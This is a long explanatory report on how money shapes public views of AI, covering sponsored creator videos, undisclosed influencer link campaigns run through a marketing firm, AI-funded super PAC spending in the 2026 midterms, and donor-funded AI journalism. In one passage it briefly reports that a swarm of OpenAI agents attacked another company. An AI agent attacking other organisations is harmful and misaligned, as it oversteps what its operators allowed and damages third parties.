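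The mainly apolitical creators are the closest match to the creators AI safety groups fund. The Better Internet Initiative, a nonprofit program, paid them as fellows to make about ten videos a year, in their own style, on policy issues they chose from its list. A program manager checked the videos and gave feedback. The fellows made about a sixth as many political videos as the mainly political creators but moved policy views about as much, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and informative. If this carries over to AI, a creator known for videos about romance novels might be more persuasive per video than a channel devoted to AI risk. Frame's first round included a creator who had recently moved from BookTok, the part of TikTok where people discuss books.

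The results also suggest that the messenger can matter more than it did for the short texts Brodeur and colleagues tested. Participants in the creator experiment had months to get to know a creator, and the creators generally had larger effects than the text messages and emails. The creators also held people's attention for much longer, so trust may explain only part of the difference.

These numbers may not apply directly to AI risk. The videos covered climate change, democracy, economic justice and public health, on which progressives already had well-developed positions. The effects came from months of viewing, so they are better evidence about the accelerator's long-term grants than about one sponsored episode. The study did not test whether telling viewers about the payment would have changed the effects. Managers of the Better Internet Initiative co-wrote the study, but only the academics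 collected and analyzed the data.

Other studies have been less encouraging for sponsors. Chmel and colleagues cite a month-long field experiment on college students that found no change in attitudes. They also cite a study of Instagram influencers who suddenly became political after the Israel–Hamas conflict broke out, which found that their loyal followers became less engaged. A creator who switches from discussing novels to warning about human extinction from AI may likewise lose the audience the sponsor is paying to reach.

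The evidence specific to AI is much weaker. Wilson, who advocates more public outreach on AI safety, had 100 people each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. The study had no control group, and participants judged the change in their own views soon after reading a text plainly written to change them. Twenty of the 100 were Wilson's friends and family.

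### Alarm, present harms and donors

Critics say the sponsored videos frighten people without good reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a small but real chance of catastrophe, which is compatible with this view because the catastrophe need not be imminent. A rebuttal video, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, argues that the SciShow episode was wrong to compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

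Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed "doomers" for inflammatory rhetoric after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is weak evidence against sponsored videos, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in quieter critics.

AI safety groups reply that the speed of AI development justifies the alarm. Their case grew stronger during 2026. When Frame's first fellows met in Berkeley that spring, loss of control was mostly a forecast. By mid-September, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. Neither event shows that extinction is likely, but creators who make videos about AI escaping human control no longer have to rely on thought experiments and have less need for a word like "murder".

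A second objection is that the videos distract from harms AI is already causing. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, said that money flowing to the opposing camps had polarized the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. The essay at fromjason.xyz likens Green's message to the ghost tours of Savannah, Georgia, which entertain visitors with ghost stories while skipping over the city's history of slavery.

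Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe make ordinary people care less about present harms. Many of the funded creators also cover other subjects. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow whose audience is about 70% women, posts mainly about AI and jobs, and a member of the second group planned investigations of AI-enabled fraud. Hickok has a stronger case about what gets funded, because none of the three topics that the Future of Life Institute put first in September 2026 mentions discrimination or civil rights.

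Critics with opposing politics raise the objection about donors. Super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump accuse AI safety groups of promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Two of the movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested early in the company. The left-leaning essay raises the suspicion that the groups want a licensing system that would let only a few large companies build advanced AI. It quotes the YouTuber Carl Brown, who said that ControlAI had approached him too and seemed like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry."

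ControlAI's stated goal makes this hard to believe. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, and estimate that they would need about $50 million a year to have a concrete chance of achieving it in the next few years. The ban would stop the most ambitious work at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI, so an investor in either company who funded the campaign would be paying to make their own shares worth less.

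The charge is stronger against groups with milder demands. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticized the company's safety practices, denied that AI safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many advocates were "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. Outsiders can judge this partly from the policies a group supports, and could judge it better if groups seeking the trust of millions of viewers disclosed their funding sources to them.

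## The Urban Legend link campaigns and undisclosed payment

Critics could attack ControlAI by name because its sponsorship of SciShow was public. People who followed conservative influencers on X had much less information about sponsorship. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 16, 2026), Philip Dowdell found that over 80 influencers had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. The campaigns had run for more than a year, and most of the posts did not mention payment.

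The link campaigns appear to have gone through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm in Virginia. Two former Trump administration staffers launched it in 2020, and it had a pool of 700 influencers by 2022, according to the Benton Institute's summary of WIRED's *Meet the Lobbyist Next Door* (2022). Some of its early clients were not conservative. The WIRED article describes posts funded by a credit union association and a Democratic group. Few people would think to look for a sponsor behind another post it describes, in which a physical therapist told her 3,900 followers about her grandmother's dementia and asked them to sign a petition for paid medical leave.

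### What the influencers promoted

Model Republic counted each promoted web address as one campaign and found at least two dozen about AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, and that the administration was right about China and AI chips. One article praised the decision to let Nvidia sell the H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Other campaigns promoted an interview with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the company's letter on open-weight AI (models that anyone can download and run). Most of the remaining articles opposed regulation or otherwise took the industry's side. Only three urged caution about AI. The latest campaign ended on November 10.

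Several clients with different aims probably paid for these campaigns, rather than the AI industry as a whole. Urban Legend works for many clients, whose campaigns sometimes conflict. An article that calls OpenAI woke doesn't help OpenAI, and Nvidia has no obvious reason to attack companies that buy its chips. The three cautionary articles suggest that someone who wanted people to worry more about AI also used the firm, apparently without a label either.

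### From a shortened link to a likely payment

A firm that pays influencers for each click has to know whose post each reader came from. Urban Legend seems to have tracked this with special links, which left a trail that outsiders could follow:

1. An influencer posts a shortened link, usually from the service Bitly.
2. The link sends the reader's browser to an address at mycreator.studio, which carries a code for the influencer and the campaign.
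3. That address forwards the browser to the promoted article almost instantly, so the reader is unlikely to notice the detour.

Click tracking is routine online and is not by itself a sign of anything improper, but here an intermediary tracked the clicks rather than the destination website. Model Republic found over 8,000 posts on X with links that went through the intermediary, most of them on subjects other than AI.

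Two pieces of evidence link mycreator.studio to Urban Legend, and together they are hard to explain unless the two are connected. First, WIRED identified exc.to as another web address the firm used for its campaigns. In 2021, exc.to links were already passing through mycreator.studio, and a creator who told WIRED about a contract with Urban Legend had used such links. Second, many mycreator.studio links lead to pages whose addresses include the tag "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and any address that lists another source also lists Urban Legend.

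The evidence of payment comes from Urban Legend's contract terms for influencers, which appear in an archived copy of its web app from December 2023. Under these terms, influencers "will be paid fees for Conversions" that the firm tracks. A conversion can be a click, a sign-up or a donation. Kaya Jones, who had shared over a hundred of the tracked links, some about AI, also invited her followers to become paid influencers and gave them a referral link to Urban Legend.

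If an influencer repeatedly posts links containing a personal code, and the firm behind the links pays for clicks under its standard terms, the influencer has very probably earned money from them. But the links don't record any payment. The terms are from 2023 and may have changed, and a post that nobody clicked would have earned nothing under them. Somebody could also have copied a link from another person's post without knowing what it was, though the code would still point to the original influencer. The evidence is therefore strong for the network as a whole, but weaker for any single post or for an influencer who shared only one or two links.

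Some of the news coverage dropped this uncertainty. Model Republic wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid, although its headline stated the payment as fact. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) also stated it as fact in the headline, but included "allegedly" in the summary underneath. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export to China* (Udinmwen, 2026) added that the campaign had reached 14 million followers. That figure probably counts people more than once if they follow several of the influencers, and many followers of an account never see a given post.

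### Who the clients were

The code in a tracked link identifies the influencer and the campaign, but not the client. Evidence about the clients has to come from other sources, and its strength varies a lot.

The best evidence of who paid is a single post that its author labeled as an advertisement and that named Build American AI. The group is a dark-money group (one that can spend on politics without having to name its donors) with ties to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The label is good evidence of who paid for that post, and probably for the campaign it belonged to, but it isn't evidence of who paid for the other campaigns. Readers also couldn't learn from the label whose money Build American AI was spending.

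The evidence is more indirect for Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Several campaigns were connected to it, partly because they promoted articles by its senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel. The group may well have paid to promote those articles, but anyone else who liked them could also have paid.

The evidence Model Republic describes that Nvidia paid is mostly that the company stood to make a great deal of money from selling chips to China. But Trump had approved the sales, so his allies also had a reason to pay for praise of them. Urban Legend, which presumably knows who its clients were, declined to comment.

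Nvidia also came up in a separate investigation that month. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation. Together, the two cases are not proof of a single Nvidia campaign, and their methods differed. Fake accounts mainly make an opinion look popular, while Urban Legend's influencers were real people whose followers had chosen to listen to them. Urban Legend's wider pool of influencers had included Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, until both stopped posting its links in November 2024.

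### Articles that someone may also have bought

Someone may have paid for several of the articles as well as for the posts that promoted them. Model Republic found signs of this at three websites:

| Website | What the investigation found |
|---|---|
| Trending Politics | The site had filed four of the five promoted articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus" |
| Lyceum, launched in June 2026 | Every policy editorial without a byline in its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign |
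| Upward News, which sells "native editorial advertisements" | Urban Legend's first link to an unsigned article praising the chip sales dates from within two and a half hours of publication |

None of the three sites replied to questions. The filing at Trending Politics comes close to an admission that someone paid for those articles. The pattern at Lyceum is also hard to explain by chance, because a marketing firm that was only looking for good articles would be unlikely to choose every unsigned editorial. The timing at Upward News is weaker evidence. It suggests that somebody planned the promotion in advance, but two and a half hours is long enough to notice a new article and create a link to it.

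If one client bought both an article and its promotion, a reader could easily mistake them for two independent opinions. In the earlier example, one independent endorsement raised a listener's belief from 30% to 63%. A second would raise it to about 87%, but two paid endorsements should leave it at 30%. Some readers who clicked through to Trending Politics may have seen that the article was sponsored, but people who saw only the influencer's post had no such warning.

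### What payment per click rewards

The way a client pays also affects what influencers write. An influencer paid a flat fee earns the same however many people respond, but one paid per click has a reason to try different wordings and use whichever gets the most clicks.

Suppose 20,000 people see a post, and 100 of them click if it describes an article plainly, while 400 click if the wording is alarming. Suppose also that an advertising label puts off a quarter of those who would have clicked. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives differ:

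| Post | Clicks | Earnings at $1 per click | Earnings from a $200 flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with a label | 75 | $75 | $200 |
| Plain, no label | 100 | $100 | $200 |
| Alarming, with a label | 300 | $300 | $200 |
| Alarming, no label | 400 | $400 | $200 |

An influencer on a flat fee gains nothing directly from alarming wording and loses nothing by adding a disclosure label. One paid per click can earn four times as much from an alarming post as from a plain one. The label then costs $100 in lost income on the alarming post and $25 on the plain one, so labeling costs most on the posts that most need it. If labels don't reduce clicks, adding one costs the influencer nothing, but alarming posts still pay more.

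Payment per click may also help explain why so many of the campaigns were about "woke" AI. Influencers earn most from articles their followers want to open, and conservative followers are probably more eager to read about woke chatbots than export licenses. Clients who know this have a reason to present their cause in terms of woke AI.

Clicks are a poor measure of persuasion. An influencer earns as much from a reader who opens an article to mock it as from one who finds it convincing. Paying for sign-ups or donations avoids this problem, but it mostly rewards influencers for finding people who already agree.

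Other companies pay for results too. The news outlet Indicator found that Mindgrasp, the company behind the AI study app Jenni, had recruited young creators by promising cash bonuses for viral videos. None of the videos Indicator reviewed disclosed the relationship on screen or in the audio. This is only weak evidence that payment by results discourages disclosure, because creators who receive flat fees often hide them too.

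In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to American adversaries. The attacks began the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* reported that the posts shared many phrases and that two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several posts presented the bill as the Democrats' work, although its sponsor and all its cosponsors were Republicans.

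Model Republic did not know whether anyone had paid for these posts, but it noted that several of the accounts appeared to have ties to past campaigns by Influenceable, another marketing firm. Influenceable had reportedly paid $1,000 or more per post and supplied talking points in an earlier campaign about soda and food benefits. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic could reach did not reply. Laura Loomer, one of the influencers, has strongly denied taking money for her posts.

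Shared wording is much weaker evidence of payment than a tracked link. Political allies often share talking points for free, and the typo shows only that two people probably copied from the same text. Even if someone did pay a flat fee for the posts, the false claims about the bill show that removing the reward for clicks doesn't make influencers careful with facts, and a client who supplies the script can put errors in it.

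The two ways of paying also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. An influencer who earns money per click can describe an article in any words that work, so the posts in a campaign may look unrelated until somebody checks the links. One who receives a flat fee for repeating talking points doesn't need a tracked link, so investigators who follow links will miss most flat-fee campaigns. Marketing firms that have read about the Urban Legend case can also hide their tracking better. Even when candidates pay influencers, viewers can usually find out only by searching campaign finance reports, where middlemen often obscure the payments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

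### Who did the investigating

Model Republic is a publication of The Midas Project, a nonprofit that calls itself a watchdog over AI companies and says it works to "counter corporate propaganda". Its founder introduced it in *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) as "a new AI safety organization" that would use public advocacy to press AI companies to govern themselves better. The investigation therefore came from a group that opposes most of the messages it investigated.

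The Midas Project's own funding is only partly public. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, it said that it relied mainly on individual donors and that its largest institutional grant was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Johnston wrote that some institutions found the work hard to support because it was "so adversarial". The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from companies in the industries it monitors and from their leaders.

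That rule does not mention investors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, as the funder of that year's grants. It lists most of those grants, and The Midas Project is not among the recipients. A critic could still point out that the fund had supported The Midas Project before it exposed attacks on Anthropic. That grant was small and two years old by then, so it is weak grounds for suspicion, but the group's larger donors may have changed since. Anyone who wants Urban Legend's clients named can fairly ask its investigators to name their donors.

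OpenAI has already made a heavy-handed attempt to find out who backs its critics. The Decoder reported that the company subpoenaed The Midas Project for all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, apparently because it suspected that large competitors were behind its critics. Johnston replied that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Elon Musk funded the group, he would have answered "man I wish".

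The group's interests matter less because readers can check its findings. Model Republic published the data behind the investigation, and anyone can see where a shortened link leads while it still works. Bias is more likely to have affected what the group chose to investigate. Its search within Urban Legend's network picked up every link that used the same tracking address, whatever the link promoted, which is how it found the three cautionary articles. But a watchdog over AI companies has less reason to look for another firm that places AI safety messages the same way.

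## Election advertising paid for by AI money

One of the posts in the Urban Legend network carried an advertising label naming Build American AI. That nonprofit is part of Leading the Future, the largest of several political networks that AI executives, investors and companies funded for the November 3, 2026 midterm elections. Most of these networks' election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors in filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so outsiders can learn far more about who paid for this advertising than about who hired the influencers.

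### The two main networks

Sataua (2026) reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about one in seven of those on the ballot. That total excludes state races, so it omits Leading the Future's funding of a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (KERA News, 2026) and any money that Meta's own super PACs spent on state races.

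Leading the Future started in August 2025. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, its founders modeled it on Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and attack hostile ones. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, supports stronger safeguards.

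The two sides are closer on policy than their competing ads suggest. An article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu said that both support some guardrails and want to protect children online. They disagree most about state laws. When Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, Anthropic said the group opposed freezing state efforts "without adequate federal safeguards".

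| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known funders | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic; its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Money from them | $125 million | $40 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Amodei |
| Committee for Democratic voters | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee for Republican voters | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
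| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Most of these figures come from FEC filings and company announcements that Koltai (2026) compiled for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the Leading the Future network had announced more than $140 million, but KERA News reported in June that it had raised only a little over $75 million. The announced total included affiliated groups and may have included money that donors had promised but not yet given.

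Several smaller groups also took part. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republicans in Senate races. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists seeking stronger AI rules, spent against a Republican in North Carolina. Innovation Council Action is a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, and it is hard to tell from federal filings whose interests it serves.

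### What a voter could trace

Few voters who saw an advertisement from American Mission would look up the committee in federal filings, and its name gives them no reason to. But those who did could trace its money to Leading the Future, and from there to Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, who have an obvious stake in AI policy.

Most of Public First's money can be traced only as far as Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors. According to Koltai, it gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to a third committee, Public First PAC. Anthropic announced its own gifts to the nonprofit, but Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the company had barred their use in elections. If Public First Action has kept to that condition, at least $24.3 million in election money came from other donors.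 *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* pointed out the same gap in May, when the sum was $3.48 million. Public First has said that its donors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, but their names and the amounts they gave remain unknown.

Anthropic's condition also restricts less than it seems to. If Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's $40 million for that purpose lets the group spend more of its other donors' money on campaign advertisements, even though Anthropic can truthfully say that none of its own money bought them.

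Leading the Future is more open about its donors than about where its money went. Birnbaum (2026) reported that the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, had complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big sent over 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. The complaint accuses them of concealing the final recipients. By late October, the amount routed this way had passed $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's investigation. Hidden donors matter more to voters than hidden contractors do, because the donors' interests explain why the advertisement exists. Hiding contractors mostly makes it harder for regulators and journalists to check what the committees bought, including whether they worked with a candidate's own consultants.

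### A "MAGA warrior" and an opponent of MAGA

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for or against midterm candidates. Google's public archive of political advertising shows which committee bought each video, and FEC filings show who funded the committee, so Koltai could trace the videos to their funders.

In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democratic candidate for Congress, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both messages. Public First's committees did much the same in Texas, where their videos supporting the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred took opposite tones about Trump.

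None of these four advertisements mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the networks' advertising often left it out. Other reporters found the same outside Google's archive. NBC News reported that the two camps' first advertisements of the year, for primaries in Texas and North Carolina, did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing its advertisement for Gober, whose closest reference to AI was praise for his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China".

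Critics of Leading the Future say its ads leave out AI because AI is unpopular. An article at Common Dreams cites an NBC News poll in which 56% of people viewed AI negatively, and argues that groups with an unpopular cause attack their opponents over unrelated issues. That may well be part of Leading the Future's reasoning, but it doesn't explain why Public First also left out AI, since large majorities of both parties support the safety rules Public First wants.

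A better explanation for both is that few people base their vote on AI, as the poll Jain reported suggests. A committee that wants a candidate to win will therefore talk about whatever wins votes in that district. In a Republican primary in Texas, loyalty to Trump probably wins far more votes than AI policy.

Voters know they are watching a political advertisement and can discount the praise, but the omission makes them likely to be wrong about what the sponsor wants. A Texas Republican who favors strict AI rules could have voted for Gober without knowing that opponents of such rules were helping him.

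### Choosing who gives the cues

An advertisement that never mentions AI is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of AI directly, but it can help decide who holds office, and so which politicians voters later take cues from. If Leading the Future helps elect a "MAGA warrior" to Congress and he later says that AI rules would hand victory to China, his supporters will hear this from a fellow Trump loyalist. His speech would carry no label disclosing that the group had helped elect him.

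The network has changed whose views reach the public with the authority of an office, even though it may not have changed the candidate's own views, just as sponsors may not change the views of creators who already agree with them. That change also fits Zaller's later view that interest groups can change what a party stands for.

Supporting candidates in both parties could make the effect much larger, since in Zaller's model cues persuade the most people when the parties agree. A network that helped elect enough allies on both sides could produce agreement about AI that looked spontaneous, because a Democrat and a Republican who disagree about everything else would seem to have reached the same view independently. This may be more than either network intends, since spending on both parties is also an ordinary way to have allies in office whoever wins.

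Campaign spending can also change what politicians say without changing who holds office. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-authored an AI safety law called the RAISE Act. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes the network's co-head, Josh Vlasto, saying that Bores was "not the last". Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in politics, thought the warning to other candidates was much of the point. She told NPR in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that other candidates would draw lessons from the race. If a legislator stays quiet about AI to avoid such an attack, voters miss a cue they would otherwise have heard. This effect is hard to measure because there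 is no count of the speeches politicians decided not to give.

Both networks also use their nonprofits to pay for messages that argue about AI. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Build American AI campaign, reportedly worth millions of dollars, that promotes data centers in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Two months later, the president told the same audience that predictions of AI catastrophe were a hoax.

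The networks therefore disclose the least about their donors when they are trying hardest to change beliefs about AI. A super PAC that runs a video about MAGA has to name its donors, but a nonprofit that runs a video about the benefits of data centers or the need for AI safeguards does not.

### The retreat after New York

The networks' biggest fight was over Bores, who ran in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores, whom Leading the Future had chosen as an example, lost. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

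Other candidates campaigned against the money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs during his run for the state Senate and won in June.

The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge's analysis for The Intercept combined FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was:

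- The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of it, or 42%, went on the contest over Bores.
- By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.
- Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats, although Sataua notes that it had $34 million in cash.

Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how much the public disliked the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, said the companies had underestimated how much people despised data centers. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the unspent cash, since it shows the groups did not lack money. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

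But some of this pattern would probably have appeared without a backlash, because a group may have other reasons to spend most of its money in the spring. Everyone on a primary ballot belongs to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose between them, and an advertisement calling someone a "MAGA warrior" gives them another cue. In November they can use the label, and most people vote for their own party whatever a super PAC tells them. Advertisers also face heavy competition for voters' attention. Koltai puts political advertising spending at more than $11 billion, so the AI networks' $79 million was less than 1% of it.

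Leading the Future also kept trying to persuade people. Build American AI's campaign for data centers began around the end of August, well after the New York primary, when public opposition to them was growing quickly. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that Wilkins cites, 61% of adults opposed new data centers near them in August, 12 points more than in March.

### What happened on November 3

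Many headlines about the results combined AI with cryptocurrency. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. About $170 million of the $250 million was crypto money, though, and some $64 million of that went on a single Senate race in Ohio. The AI networks' own record in notable races, from Sataua's and White's figures, looks like this:

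| Race | Network and spending | Candidate it favored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's American Mission, with a pro-data center super PAC: $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000, in the primary | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
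| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000, in the primary | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against his opponent | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |

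Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. But the candidates' party explains the results in the table more simply. Both Democrats won and five of the six Republicans lost, whichever network had helped them, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Alliance for a Better Future backed Republicans in Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. In Florida, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost by five points.

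Opposition to AI may have contributed to the Democrats' good year. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centers shaped some important races, and Stan notes that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures the same night. The most suggestive case is South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points. Voters who knew little about AI policy could have taken the industry's support for Graham as a reason to vote against her. Nobody can tell from one race whether that support lost Graham more votes than $4.8 million of advertising won her.

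In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future ran one of the few advertisements that mentioned AI. It promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The group's candidate, Senator Roger Marshall, lost his seat, but AI money in the race totaled only $81,000, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the message persuaded anyone. The advertisement tied support for AI to one party far more openly than the usual advertisements did.

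How politicians interpret the results will depend partly on which races they count. Fairshake told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the same network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, so it could advertise a similar success rate. A member of Congress who heard only the overall success rate would overestimate the danger of supporting an AI law the network opposes, and might decide to say nothing about it.

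## Funding behind journalism, research and polls on AI

Funders with strong views about AI, or with money at stake in it, help pay for journalism, academic research and polls. People can assume that an interested party paid for a campaign advertisement, but they tend to be less wary of these sources because they expect newspapers, universities and pollsters to be impartial. The funders usually support an institution or a person rather than a particular message. This leaves editors and researchers free to reach their own conclusions, but it also makes the money easy to overlook.

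### Reporters on a nonprofit's payroll

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays journalists to cover AI in other organizations' newsrooms. Its fellows train for three months, then report for nine months at outlets that have included Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

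In October 2026, Tarbell began funding whole teams and programs as well, and said it would give at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports the first two grants: $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show by Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR, and $250,000 to an NPR team that covers power and influence. The two grants total almost twice the roughly $400,000 Tarbell had committed over the previous four years, mostly to early-career journalists and single reporting projects, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

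Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up to give away their fortune. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 funders. Coefficient Giving gave 89% of it, Jaan Tallinn 8% and the Future of Life Institute about 1%. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

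The largest donor has a purpose beyond good journalism. Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good* reproduces the foundation's description of a $999,000 grant for the fellowship. The foundation filed the grant under building the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. A donor can have that aim without interfering in reporters' work if it expects more and better coverage of AI to make people take the risks seriously.

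Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, describes two firewalls, one between Tarbell and its donors and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Fellows answer to their newsroom editors. Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000, and it asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

These rules make it hard for a donor to dictate a story, but the money still affects how many reporters cover AI and, through Tarbell's selection of fellows, who some of them are. NBC News took on a fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. If a newsroom gets AI reporters for free while it cuts others, AI will take up a larger share of its coverage.

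### Complaints about Tarbell's donors

The NBC fellow soon wrote about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits that had criticized it. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, also funds Tarbell. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

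OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the connection, but the connection was small, and OpenAI apparently found no error in the story. Crosson said it was "telling" that the company attacked the reporting's backers instead of addressing its findings. Tani noted that some fellows had also been critical of Anthropic, but he still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organization with a point of view. His outlet, Semafor, had briefly taken on a fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

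The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, and that many of their angles were popular with AI safety advocates. But the review had no comparison group. The angles it listed included deepfakes, cheating, data centers' energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and any reporter covering AI in 2025 was likely to write about those. A fair test would compare the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets in the same months, using raters who didn't know which articles were by fellows.

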